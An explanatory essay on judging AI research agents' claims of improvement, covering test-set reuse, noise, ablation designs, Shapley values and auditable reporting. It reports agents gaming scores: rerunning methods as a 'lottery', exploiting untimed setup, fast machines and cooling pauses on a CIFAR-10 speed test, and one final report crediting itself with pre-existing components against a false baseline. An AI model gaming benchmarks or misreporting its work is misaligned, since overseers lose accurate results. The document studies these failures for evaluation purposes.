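The restriction to a single use is essential because if the agent sees a disappointing result, revises its system and tries again, the test data become a second validation set. After 20 rounds, the best test score will be inflated in the same way as the best of 20 seeds. Luo and colleagues also recommend using the test data only once, and note that automated systems carry a greater risk than people because they can produce and compare so many candidates.

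Using a test set only once removes the selection effect but not the noise. With 1,000 test photographs, an accuracy near 82% has a standard error of 1.2 points, because another 1,000 photographs would be somewhat easier or harder. Extra seeds don't reduce this error, since every run is tested on the same photographs. Comparing two versions on the same photographs helps, because only photographs that exactly one version classifies correctly affect the difference in accuracy. If there are 100 of these among the 1,000, the difference has a standard error of about 1 point. A 2-point gain would then be just large enough to take seriously, and detecting a half-point gain would require a much larger test set.

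### Gains that held up

Some agents' gains do hold up under such a test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models. The behaviors included deception, flattery of users and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. The researchers did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

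For each behavior, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It could read the other agents' results. A separate program did the scoring, and the agents never saw the test questions.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

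share of the gap closed = (new score − baseline) ÷ (perfect score − baseline)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share across the benchmarks, which drops to zero if the score on any one benchmark fails to improve. This gives some protection against noise, because a method can't score well through luck on a single benchmark.

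The researchers kept one further benchmark for each behavior entirely hidden from the agents. On all ten hidden benchmarks, the agents' top method beat the untrained model. If the methods had done nothing, ten wins out of ten would have had a chance of about 1 in 1,000, assuming the comparisons were independent. (They were not quite independent, because the ten behaviors shared five starting models.)

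Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmarks to decide which of the leading methods to test further. They recognize that this turned the benchmarks into validation data for that choice, so they relied on Petri, an auditing tool that had played no part in it. In Petri, an AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior over several turns of conversation. The selected methods did better than the untrained models in almost all of these audits. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

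Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered. When the agents optimized only one, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. This is a reason for caution about loops such as autoresearch, which optimize a single metric.

Noise still affects other claims from the project. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it too high. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the difference, though. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good and a single 200-question benchmark decided the winner, with a baseline of 50%. The best method would then appear to close about 19 percentage points more of the gap than it really did, far less than the 65 points between the agents and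 the humans. The agents probably benefited more from being able to revise their ideas after seeing results, which the humans who proposed ideas couldn't do. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Anthropic also states that the methods improved the models without degrading their capabilities, but the evidence for this is weaker. The project rejected a method only if it caused a statistically clear drop on a test of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The instruction test had only 200 prompts, so a drop had to reach 11 to 13 points to be statistically clear. Scores on that test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was statistically clear, but ten drops out of ten are as unlikely by chance as ten wins out of ten. The methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.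 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check only rules out a collapse.

The agents in this project also reran the same method in the hope of a better score. A monitoring program searched the records of all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39, and in 26 of those the cheating was this kind of rerun. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model" and concluded that repeating the run was rational, which is correct under a rule that rewards the highest score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behavior, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported method.

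In a later experiment, the researchers let an agent optimize the Petri score directly. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of training an early version of Opus 4.8, and the best reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because Petri was no longer a held-out test.

An industrial trial also produced a gain that lasted. Sina's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026) reports that engineers at Amazon adapted autoresearch for two book recommendation systems and ran it for twelve weeks. In one system, the agent spent five rounds refining a single design without recognizing that its changes made no difference, while the scores stayed within a band of ±0.008. In the other, with the agent's changes, the share of cases where the customer's next purchase was one of six recommended books rose from 3.79% to 6.90%. That result held on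 11 evaluation dates, with a variation of ±0.28 percentage points. The gain is about 11 times the variation, so chance is not a serious explanation.

### How rarely success repeats

Even if a gain is real, the agent may not be able to produce another one, because its results vary from one attempt to the next. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) measured this using five research papers from leading 2025 conferences. It removed the new method from each paper's code but kept the data, the scoring code and the older methods used as baselines. An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to beat those baselines with its own method. It made three attempts at each task, with up to 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt.

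The agent beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 attempts. The table shows one measure per task, and higher is better in every row.

| Task and measure | Average of 3 attempts | Best of 3 | Strongest baseline | Removed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones (accuracy, %) | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Processing materials science texts (F1 score) | 14.1 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
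| Matching images to captions (recall, %) | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining predictions from time series (CPD) | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Learning by trial and error (average return) | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

The success came in the time series task, where the agent even beat the paper's method on one of the task's two measures. The table shows only that measure, on which the agent scored 0.589. On the other, the same attempt scored 0.525, below both the baseline (0.573) and the paper's method (0.602). The 11.5% gain that Garikaparthi and colleagues report is an average over the two measures. The result is a real success by the rules of the test, but a less complete one than the 0.589 suggests.

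The gap between the average and the best attempt is much wider than seed noise would produce. In the materials task, one attempt gave a usable result and the other two counted as zero. A normal distribution describes such results poorly, because attempts often either work or fail outright. Reporting only the best of three then hides failures, which matters more than gaining half a point by luck.

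One success in 15 is also a very imprecise estimate, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%. Even if the true rate were 1 in 15, a developer who made 15 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success, and outsiders who saw only that success would not know how unusual it was.

Garikaparthi and colleagues tried several ways to make the agent more reliable. They gave the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10, but the agent spent much of the extra time on retries and did no better. They also told the agent the main idea of the removed method. In two tasks it implemented the idea but still scored below the baseline, much like the InnovationEval agents that knew about SDPO. In the reinforcement learning task, the agent understood the hint to train the system partly on artificially generated experience, but its generator never produced any, and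 the final score was under 2% of the published one.

Repeated attempts also produced hardly any new ideas to test. In more than 20 attempts at the first task in the table, the agent always combined the same two known techniques under different names. The extra attempts mainly gave it more chances to get the code right.

Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, showed a similar gap between their best and usual results. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones probably succeed more often than once in 15 attempts. Testing this for any model requires running it several times on each task and reporting every attempt, including those that produced nothing.

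## Finding which change produced the gain

An agent's gain can pass all the checks so far and still be credited to the wrong change. Agents often make several edits before reporting a result, and comparing the old program with the new one measures only their combined effect. In the leaf example, the agent added edge sharpening and ten extra training passes together, and a rerun without the sharpening kept 1.6 of the 2 points.

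To separate the effects of the changes, someone has to run versions of the program that contain only some of the changes. There are several ways to choose those versions, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same program.

### Removing changes and adding them

Suppose an agent makes two changes, A and B, and credits its gain to A. The table gives two possible sets of scores, with each score averaged over enough seeds to make noise negligible.

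| Version | B does nearly everything | A and B overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Only A | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| Only B | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| A and B | 72.1 | 72.2 |

If B produces nearly all of the gain, any sensible test shows that the agent is wrong. Removing A from the full version lowers the score by 0.1 points, while removing B lowers it by 1.9. Adding A to the baseline raises the score by 0.2 points, while adding B raises it by 2.0.

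If A and B overlap, each might add 2.0 points alone but only 2.2 together. Removing either one then lowers the score by only 0.2 points, because the other still provides most of the gain. A reader who saw only the removals would conclude that neither change matters much. Adding the changes one at a time shows that each is effective alone, but summing those two results gives 4.0 points, almost twice the real gain.

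Adding one change at a time has the opposite weakness: it misses changes that work only together. If A and B did nothing separately but gained 2 points as a pair, adding either one alone would show no effect, while removing either one from the pair would lose the full 2 points. Prime Intellect saw something like this in its speed benchmark. When Claude Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together.

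Removing a change from the finished program is the right test for deciding whether to keep it there. Adding it to the baseline by itself is better for deciding whether to try the change alone in another program that resembles the baseline.

### Shapley values

Running every combination of changes reveals all of these effects, but it produces a lot of numbers. Shapley values, which come from game theory, reduce them to one number per change:

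1. List every order in which the changes could be added to the baseline.
2. For each order, add the changes one by one and note how much the score moves at each step.
3. Average each change's contributions over all the orders.

When B produces nearly all of the gain, adding A first credits A with 0.2 points and B with 1.9, while adding B first credits B with 2.0 and A with 0.1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.15 for A and 1.95 for B. When the gains from A and B overlap, whichever is added first gets credit for 2.0 points and the other for 0.2, so each has a Shapley value of 1.1.

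For n changes, write v(S) for the score of the version that contains the set of changes S. The Shapley value of change i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of changes in S.

*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to explain why a tuned set of hyperparameters beats the default one. Shapley values add up to the total gain. A change that has no effect in any combination gets zero, and two changes that contribute equally in every combination get equal credit. *HyperSHAP* also measures interactions, which for two changes is the score with both, minus the two scores with one, plus the baseline. For the overlapping changes, this is 72.2 − 72.0 − 72.0 + 70.0 = −1.8. A negative interaction means that the changes are partly redundant, and a positive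 one means that they help each other. In the benchmarks studied, single hyperparameters and small groups explained most of the improvement, although larger groups also interacted.

Shapley values divide credit fairly, but they can be unhelpful for deciding which changes to keep or reuse. Adding or removing one of the overlapping changes never shifts the score by 1.1 points. Dropping B lowers the score by 0.2, and moving A to a program without B might raise that program's score by 2.0. Reporting the four scores is therefore more useful than reporting the two Shapley values. Some combinations may also be impossible to run, for example if B modifies a layer that A introduced.

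### What the designs cost

Suppose an agent has made six changes and each version needs five seeds. Removing one change at a time takes eight versions (the baseline, the full program and six versions with one change missing), or 40 runs. Six changes can be combined in 2⁶ = 64 ways, so testing every combination takes 320 runs. At autoresearch's rate of twelve runs an hour, removing one change at a time takes a little over three hours, and testing every combination takes over 26.

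| Design | Versions | Runs with five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 8 | 40 |
| Add one at a time | 8 | 40 |
| Both | 14 | 70 |
| Ablation path | 22 | 110 |
| All combinations, for exact Shapley values | 64 | 320 |

*Facilitating Database Tuning with Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2021) describes a compromise called the ablation path. It starts from the default settings, tries each remaining change, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats until it reaches the tuned settings. Each change gets credit for the improvement measured when it was added. With the two overlapping changes, noise would determine which was added first, and that one would get 2.0 points of credit while the other got 0.2.

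The number of runs needed to test all combinations doubles with each added change. Ten changes would take 5,120 runs, compared with 60 for single removals. But each run in the larger design provides more information, because it helps to measure every change. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, five seeds per version measure the effect of a removal with a standard error of 0.32 points, which is too imprecise to detect an effect of 0.2 points. The 320 runs that test all combinations of six changes measure each change's Shapley value with a standard error of about 0.08 points, compared with 0.11 points for the effect of each removal if all 320 runs were spent on single removals.

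With six changes, it is therefore reasonable to run each of the 64 combinations only once. This gives a standard error of about 0.19 on each Shapley value, but the individual scores are too noisy to show which changes overlap.

An agent usually tunes its program with all the changes in place, so in all of these designs, removing one change leaves the others with settings chosen for the full program. The score may drop because the learning rate is now wrong, and the removed change gets credit for that drop. Retuning every version is fairer but again multiplies the compute required.

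### Credit that depends on when you ask

In real projects, the effect of adding a component can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let a language model work for ten weeks as the sole researcher on an unusual image classifier. The agent tried about a hundred changes, one at a time, and kept those that improved the score. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, a gain of 26.92 points.

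The first change the agent kept was adding a feedforward layer, a standard component that the starting design lacked. It added 21.41 points, or 80% of the total gain. In its 39th experiment, the agent tested removing the feedforward layer and lost only 1.07 points. If both experiments involved the same layers, other changes were probably providing most of the layer's original benefit by then. The 80% figure correctly describes the gain when the layer was added, but it greatly overstates how much the later program depended on it.

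Safdar and Saadeldin credit two other changes with 0.12 points each, or 12 images on CIFAR-10's usual 10,000-image test set. Gains this small may be due to chance, because the agent never studied how much its results varied between seeds, although its instructions suggested it.

However, the agent did run an ablation of the new component after almost every success, without being told to. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system that makes ablation a fixed stage. One agent plans the ablations, another changes the code and runs them, and a third uses the results to decide whether to improve the method. If the method changes, the system plans and runs the ablations again.

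Removing components can also show that several matter without showing which matters most. *YouRA* (2026) tested another research system by removing each of its four main components in turn, on ten tasks with three language models. Every removal lowered the judges' average score by more than chance would explain. The paper notes that these tests do not rank the components, a caution that many ablation tables omit.

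### One edit with nearly all the gain

In *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) had coding agents redesign programs that control robots. One of these programs, MapGPT, uses a language model to follow directions through a building. Two search procedures, KDLoop and AFlow, each produced a version that did better on held-out tasks. Zhou and colleagues then added each edit alone to the original program and ran all the held-out tasks three times.

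| Version of MapGPT | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.4% | |
| KDLoop: new descriptions of possible moves | 45.1% | +5.7 |
| KDLoop: check before stopping | 39.7% | +0.3 |
| KDLoop: full version | 44.9% | +5.6 |
| AFlow: ignore small differences in elevation | 44.6% | +5.2 |
| AFlow: decision rules | 39.2% | −0.2 |
| AFlow: labels on past moves | 35.8% | −3.6 |
| AFlow: full version | 46.0% | +6.6 |

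In each version, one edit accounts for most of the gain. The coding agents did not work this out during their search. They had detailed logs of every task, but they often relied on the overall success rate instead of tracing changes in it to particular episodes.

This table isn't enough reason to delete AFlow's labels. Adding the labels alone lowered the score by 3.6 points, but the full version contains them and still does better than the elevation edit alone. The three separate effects sum to 1.4 points, compared with 6.6 for the full version. Noise could explain much of that gap, since each figure averages only three passes, or the labels may help when the other edits are present. A removal test, which scores the full version without the labels, would show whether they help.

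The selected version of another program, SmartWay, scored 4 points higher during the search but 9 points lower on held-out tasks. Adding the edits individually showed why. One edit, which took a vote among three answers from the language model, lowered the score by 7 points by itself.

Zhou and colleagues also tested KDLoop's best MapGPT edit on two real robots, where successes rose from 18 to 24 out of 48. The increase is encouraging, but chance could easily produce a difference of six successes.

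### Changes that never took effect

It helps to check that the program used a change before measuring its effect. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analyzed 10,469 experiments in which two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The agents chose settings in a configuration file, but the code silently ignored some of them. For example, it always averaged the video frames, even when an agent had selected a method that learns which frames matter. While the code had this bug, any difference measured between the two methods was noise, because both settings ran the same program.

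An agent repaired most crashes, and 52 of its 64 repairs worked the first time. The ignored settings caused no crash, and humans had to debug them. Another bug caused the system to evaluate 8,730 experiments on a contaminated test set.

A simple test is to change one setting and rerun with the same seed. If the results differ no more than those of two identical runs, the setting either has no effect or the code doesn't use it. Logs can also show whether a change was used. *Organon* (2026), which describes an agent that revises its own search method, counts a revision only if the agent activated it and later searches used it. The paper says this analysis still doesn't estimate the effect of individual revisions, since the records don't show what would have happened without them.

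### What "94% explained" means

Li's headline result is that architecture explains 94% of the variation in performance. That sounds like an answer to the question of what caused the gain, but it answers a different one. Li divided 838 experiments into 12 groups by backbone (the pretrained model that turns each video into numbers) and encoder (the part that combines those numbers over time). The 94% is the variation between the groups' averages as a share of all variation:

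share explained = variation between groups ÷ total variation

This share depends on which experiments the agents ran. When Li took ten experiments from each of 11 groups, so that every group counted equally, the share fell to 50%, even though the architectures were no better or worse than before.

"Architecture" here also covers both the pretrained backbone and the encoder. Among the 2,039 experiments with the best backbone, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variation. The agents' important discovery was therefore which backbone to use, and an agent that credited its gain to the encoder would be mostly wrong.

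The analysis also measures differences among experiments, not how the best score rose. That score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245 while four bugs were being fixed, with a jump at each fix, and Li attributes most of the progress over the full project to these repairs. Someone who read only the 94% figure might credit the agents' designs with the whole improvement, much of which came from debugging.

### An experiment designed to divide the credit

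Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, set up a comparison for this purpose. Wijaya ran autoresearch with GPT-5.4 on three kinds of data: English text, proteins, and molecules written as strings of characters. In one condition, the agent could change anything in the training file. In another, it could change only hyperparameters. A third condition used random architectures, and a fourth left the program alone. With each score being a number of bits per byte, where lower is better, the split is:

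- gain from tuning = unchanged program − tuning-only agent
- gain from architecture = tuning-only agent − full agent

On English text, the unchanged program scored 1.153, the tuning-only agent 1.147 and the full agent 1.123, so architecture accounted for 81% of the gain. On molecules, the tuning-only agent scored 0.581, better than the full agent's 0.586, so by the same formula tuning accounted for 151% of the gain and architecture for −51%.

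The negative figure probably arose because the agent spent too many of its roughly 100 experiments on architecture when the original was already good enough. It doesn't show that the architecture changes damaged the program, since the agent kept only edits that improved the score and could have made the same tuning changes as the tuning-only agent. The difference in final scores could be chance, but the tuning-only agent also improved significantly faster.

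The split also depends on order, because tuning is credited first and the remaining gain is attributed to architecture. A condition in which the agent could change only the architecture would show how much the two effects overlap. The percentages are rough because each condition had only three to five runs, and on proteins the differences were too small to support any conclusion.

### The CIFAR-10 speed test

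In July 2026, Fulcrum, which is developing a benchmark for AI research, published a test that separates an agent's real gain from several false ones. The task was to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible on a single NVIDIA A100 graphics processor. People had already put a lot of work into reducing this time. Jordan (2024) reported 3.29 seconds in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, Jordan's later code took 2.59 seconds, and a program from Hiverge then took 1.98 seconds.

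Fulcrum tested Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each model made five attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text read or written) per attempt. The agents could run code but had no internet access. They all started from Hiverge's program, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve it, so Fulcrum gave those two Jordan's program instead.

Fable's best attempt did set a record. Fulcrum removed the changes that only affected the measurement, ran the old and new programs 200 times each, and found that training time fell from 1.978 to 1.828 seconds, or 7.6%. Fulcrum credits the gain to progressive resizing, which means training first on images shrunk from 32 × 32 pixels to 24 × 24, then on 28 × 28, and finally at full size. Small images contain less information, so training needs slightly more steps, but the early steps are so much faster that the total time falls. The technique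 was common in speed contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 programs. Four of Fable's five attempts included some form of it.

The other apparent gains came from the following tricks:

- **Untimed setup.** Fable prepared the training images before the clock started, while the original program did this on the clock. With this advantage, the time would have been 1.766 seconds.
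- **Fast machines.** The test ran on rented machines that differed slightly in speed. Selecting the faster ones could reduce the time further, to 1.726 seconds.
- **Cooling pauses.** The program waited 60 seconds before each timed run so that the processor could cool down, which saved about 0.009 seconds.

The measured time fell by 0.252 seconds, from 1.978 to 1.726, but only 0.150 seconds of that, about 60%, came from better training. To exclude the rest, Fulcrum counted setup in every program's time, used a single class of machine and averaged over many machines.

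Fulcrum also reports a 22.0% improvement for Fable, but that figure is not comparable with the 7.6%. It comes from the harness the agents used while they worked, in which Hiverge's program took about 2.16 seconds instead of 1.98. That harness measured submissions only 4 to 16 times each and scored them with the tricks included. The difference between the two percentages therefore does not measure how much Fable cheated.

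The agent understood some of its false gains well. It noticed that the first run in each batch was about 0.02 seconds faster than the next three, suspected that the processor's temperature was responsible, and added the pause to exploit this for a worthless improvement. It also reserved the word "genuine" for changes to the algorithm and low-level code, so it probably knew that pauses and fast machines did not make training more efficient. But it seems to have considered the untimed setup legitimate, since it listed that setup among its main techniques.

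Many of the tricks appeared after the agent had finished what it considered the real work, when the scaffold's instructions required it to keep improving the score until its budget ran out. This doesn't excuse the tricks, but it suggests that some would not have appeared if the agent had been allowed to stop.

The worst attribution came from the attempt that missed progressive resizing. Its changes produced no net speedup beyond chance differences between machines. But its final report claimed an improvement from a baseline of about 12 seconds to 1.88, and credited a compact network, a special first layer and an improved optimizer. All three were already in the program the agent was given, and the actual baseline was about 2.17 seconds. Comparing the first and last versions of the file would have shown this in minutes, without any training runs.

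Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved Jordan's program by about 23%, again in the slower harness. Fulcrum had lengthened the training schedule to 10.5 passes over the data so that the starting program would reliably reach 94%, and every attempt shortened it to between 9.0 and 9.75. Fulcrum attributes the large majority of the gain to the shorter schedule. That may be an overestimate, because if time is proportional to the number of passes, the cut saves between 7% and 14%, at most about 60% of the gain. Either way, much of the improvement came from removing training that Fulcrum had added.

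### Does a real gain need an explanation?

Knowing which change produced the gain matters more when someone wants to simplify the program, reuse part of it or improve it further. Someone who only wants a faster classifier, and will use the whole program unchanged for the task on which it was tested, can fairly argue that ablations are unnecessary. The 1.828 seconds are real whatever caused them, and each run spent on an ablation is a run not spent on a new idea.

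Attribution shows which changes to keep. In Prime Intellect's benchmark, the stronger models repeated their ablations after each successful change and deleted whatever had stopped helping. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms that had produced its previous record because a new form of normalization had made them useless. This doesn't prove that the ablations caused the stronger models' success, since those models also do many other things better. But a program with fewer useless parts is easier to work on.

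To reuse an improvement, researchers need to know which change produced it and under what conditions. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found that mixup, which blends pairs of training images, lowered the score on CIFAR-10 by 0.68 points. With a larger model on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of 10, mixup raised the score by 0.77 points. The effects of two other training choices reversed in the same way. The agent had carried over its old settings and retested them only after a human told it to. These were single comparisons, so some of the reversals may be noise, but they are a good reason to record the dataset and model size with every attribution.

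Claims that a change transfers to other data need the same care. Wijaya reports that all 41 of the agent's architectural innovations worked on the other kinds of data with less than 1% loss. On molecules, though, 1% of the score is about 0.006 bits per byte and the agent's whole gain was 0.010, so an innovation could lose more than half of that gain and still count as transferring.

False explanations can also stop an agent from finding the next improvement. In one attempt at the CIFAR-10 test, Opus 4.8 listed progressive resizing as an idea. It then wrongly recalled that the fastest versions of Jordan's program already got their speed from working at lower resolution, and never tried resizing. No such version existed, and resizing gave Fable the record. The InnovationEval write-ups could misdirect readers in a similar way because they featured mechanisms that contributed little.

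An agent can sensibly do little attribution during the search and more before publishing a claim. For most projects, it would be enough to remove the surviving changes one at a time once the search is over, then test pairs if the individual effects don't sum to roughly the total gain. If even that is impractical, the agent can still report accurately that the changes together improved the score and that their individual contributions are unknown.

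### Why a change works

An ablation shows that a change matters in a particular program, but it doesn't show why. Suppose runs with many seeds confirmed that edge sharpening adds 0.4 points to the leaf classifier's score. The agent's explanation, that sharpening brings out the veins, could still be false. Sharpening might instead help by making the leaf outlines clearer, or by increasing the contrast of dark photographs.

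Testing the explanation requires an experiment whose result depends on which possible reason is correct. For example, one version could sharpen only the inside of each leaf and another only its outline. If the gain comes from sharpening the veins, the first version should keep most of it and the second should lose it. When a change adds a new layer, it is useful to compare that layer with an ordinary one of the same size, because the gain may come from having a bigger model.

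Safdar and Saadeldin's agent gave an explanation that went further than its evidence. It twice tried splitting the attention part of its network into several parallel "heads", a standard design, and accuracy fell both times. The agent attributed this to each head having too little information to compare channels properly. That is plausible, and Safdar and Saadeldin note that an earlier published design uses a single head for the same reason. But the two experiments show only that the split did worse, which is also consistent with other explanations.

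The MapGPT results come closer to identifying a reason for the gain. KDLoop's successful edit both tolerated small differences in elevation and reworded the descriptions of directions, and the ablation tested the two changes only together. AFlow independently found an edit that tolerated elevation differences without the new wording, and that edit gained nearly as much. The tolerance is therefore probably what helped, although the two edits also differ in other ways. Running KDLoop's edit without the new wording would be a better test.

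## What a report must contain to be checkable

Outsiders caught the errors described so far because they had the logs, the agent's code, or the hardware to rerun it. Readers of an ordinary report have none of these. Developers can change that by requiring an agent to supply specific evidence with each improvement claim, and most of this evidence takes little extra work to produce.

### The least evidence for each claim

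"Edge sharpening raises accuracy by 2 points" contains five claims. The table lists the minimum evidence an outsider would need to confirm or refute each one.

| Claim | Least evidence | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The run took place | The log and result file behind the score, a hash of the code and settings that produced them, and a list of every run the agent started | The score is not in the file, or the code lacks the change |
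| The score is valid | The evaluation harness, the number of examples it scored, a statement of what the agent could read and edit, and one score on a held-out test | The harness skipped examples, or the gain disappears on the held-out test |
| The baseline was fair | The baseline's own logs from the same harness and data, with its training time and number of tuning trials | The baseline catches up when it gets the same time and tuning |
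| The gain exceeds noise | Scores for both versions on several new seeds, and the number of versions the agent tried | The average gain on new seeds is no larger than chance would produce |
| This change caused the gain | Runs of the full version with only this change removed, and a prediction of the loss made beforehand | The loss is much smaller than the prediction |

A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Any edit to the file changes the hash, so a reader can tell by comparing hashes whether the code in the report is the code that ran.

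The first three rows mainly require files the agent produces anyway, while the last two require new training runs. The leaf classifier would need 24 runs, with eight seeds each for the baseline, the full version and the version without sharpening. That would take two hours at autoresearch's pace.

### An attribution that can fail

In the version below, the agent states what result would contradict its claim about edge sharpening, which it left out of its original sentence. The agent fills in the first four rows before the runs start and the last two afterwards.

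| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | The step that sharpens edges in each photograph |
| Matched comparison | The full version against the same version with the sharpening step deleted. Both train for 30 passes on the same 8,000 photographs, with the same settings and harness |
| Seeds | Eight new seeds for each version, with every score reported |
| Predicted loss on removal | 2.0 points of validation accuracy. The attribution fails if the measured loss is below 1.0 point |
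| Result | 82.9% with sharpening and 82.5% without, a loss of 0.4 points (95% interval: −0.6 to 1.4) |
| Verdict | The attribution fails. The edit as a whole still beats the baseline, but sharpening does not account for most of the gain |

The leaf classifier's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so with eight seeds per version, the difference in mean scores has a standard error of 0.5 points. The 1.0-point threshold is two standard errors from both 0 and 2, so a useless step would pass about 2% of the time, and a step worth 2 points would fail equally often.

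The threshold has to be set before the runs. Otherwise, the agent could present the 0.4-point loss as confirmation that sharpening helps, although the data are also consistent with no effect.

### Claim drift

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a research system designed to keep records of this kind. It reads the literature, proposes a method as a list of components, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports on them. Each stage has a contract that lists its inputs, the files the agent may change, the outputs it must deliver and the checks those outputs must pass. One agent does the work and another inspects the resulting files. A written summary of progress is not enough to complete a stage.

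The system is meant to prevent what Wang and colleagues call claim drift, an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments it relies on. Changing the design halfway through is not drift if the description and conclusion change with it. Their audit checks three relations:

- **Evidence to idea:** the cited papers found what the claim attributes to them, under the conditions it states.
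- **Idea to implementation:** the design credited with the result is the design that ran.
- **Experiment to claim:** the completed experiments support the claim's scope, certainty and attribution.

XCIENTIST's own work on traffic forecasting shows how the second relation can fail. The plan was to add a correction to an existing model, Graph WaveNet, but the first version of the code replaced the model entirely. Crediting that version's score to "Graph WaveNet plus a correction" would have been drift. The replacement did worse than Graph WaveNet, and later versions restored the original model.

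For each relation that a claim depends on, the audit classifies the claim as supported, drifted or unverifiable. It then calculates

audit claim drift rate = (drifted + unverifiable) ÷ all claims that depend on the relation

The name is a little misleading, because an unverifiable claim may be true.

Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with three other research systems (EvoScientist, InternAgent-1.5 and The AI Scientist-v2). The tasks were to improve a memory system for language model agents, forecast traffic, and train neural networks to solve heat equations. A language model extracted the claims from each system's reports and judged them against the surviving files. XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across the nine combinations of task and relation, and were lower than every other system's in all nine. The table adds up the counts for all nine combinations, so a claim that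 depends on two relations counts twice.

| System | Claims checked | Drifted | Unverifiable | Audit rate | Drifted after a wider search | Still unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 | 26 | 8.0% | 4 | 3 |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 | 56 | 51.4% | 9 | 9 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 | 65 | 64.0% | 16 | 9 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 | 51 | 47.5% | 23 | 7 |

Fewer unverifiable claims account for about 93% of the gap between XCIENTIST's audit rate and the combined rate of the other three. XCIENTIST and EvoScientist had similar shares of confirmed mismatches (0.8% and 0.9%), although an auditor can confirm a mismatch only where records exist.

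The last two columns show the results of a wider search for evidence, which Wang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra run on all 198 unverifiable claims. Of the 172 claims from the other three systems, 113 turned out to be supported and 34 had drifted. Most claims with missing records were therefore true, but about one in five was false, and a reader of the report could not have told which.

The comparison warrants caution. Wang and colleagues audited their own system, using categories that its records were designed around. The audit judged each system on its own claims, and XCIENTIST made about three times as many as any other, so it could have achieved a lower rate partly by making many small claims that are easy to trace. The audit also covers only one set of records per task, not repeated runs, and does not show which part of XCIENTIST helped.

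People reviewed 20 of the verdicts, kept 14 and changed six to "supported". They changed five of those six because they found run records that the language model had not seen. Whether a claim is judged "unverifiable" therefore depends partly on how thoroughly someone searches for records.

Two of those 20 cases show that a small gap in the records can make a claim uncheckable. EvoScientist kept copies of its source code, with hashes, but nothing connected them to the runs that produced its results, so the claim stayed unverifiable. For InternAgent-1.5, the reviewers found run records whose hashes matched the code, which settled the question. A launch script can save the hash every time it starts a run.

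Another case shows why a report should describe exactly how a component was removed. XCIENTIST claimed that one part of its heat-equation network was essential because disabling it ruined the results. But the test skipped only that part's training and left its random or frozen output in the final prediction. A network that adds a meaningless output to a good one will do badly even if it would do well with the part removed. Both the automated audit and the human reviewers classed this claim as drifted.

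### A gain that its components don't explain

Good records can still leave it unclear which part of a system caused a gain, as with XCIENTIST's memory system. The memory system raised the F1 score, which measures how closely answers match reference answers, from 0.306 to 0.391 and cut the average amount of text per question by 64%. But some components were never disabled in a matched test, so Wang and colleagues credit the gain to the whole system rather than to any one part. That is the right conclusion from incomplete ablations, and the system's records made the missing tests easy to see.

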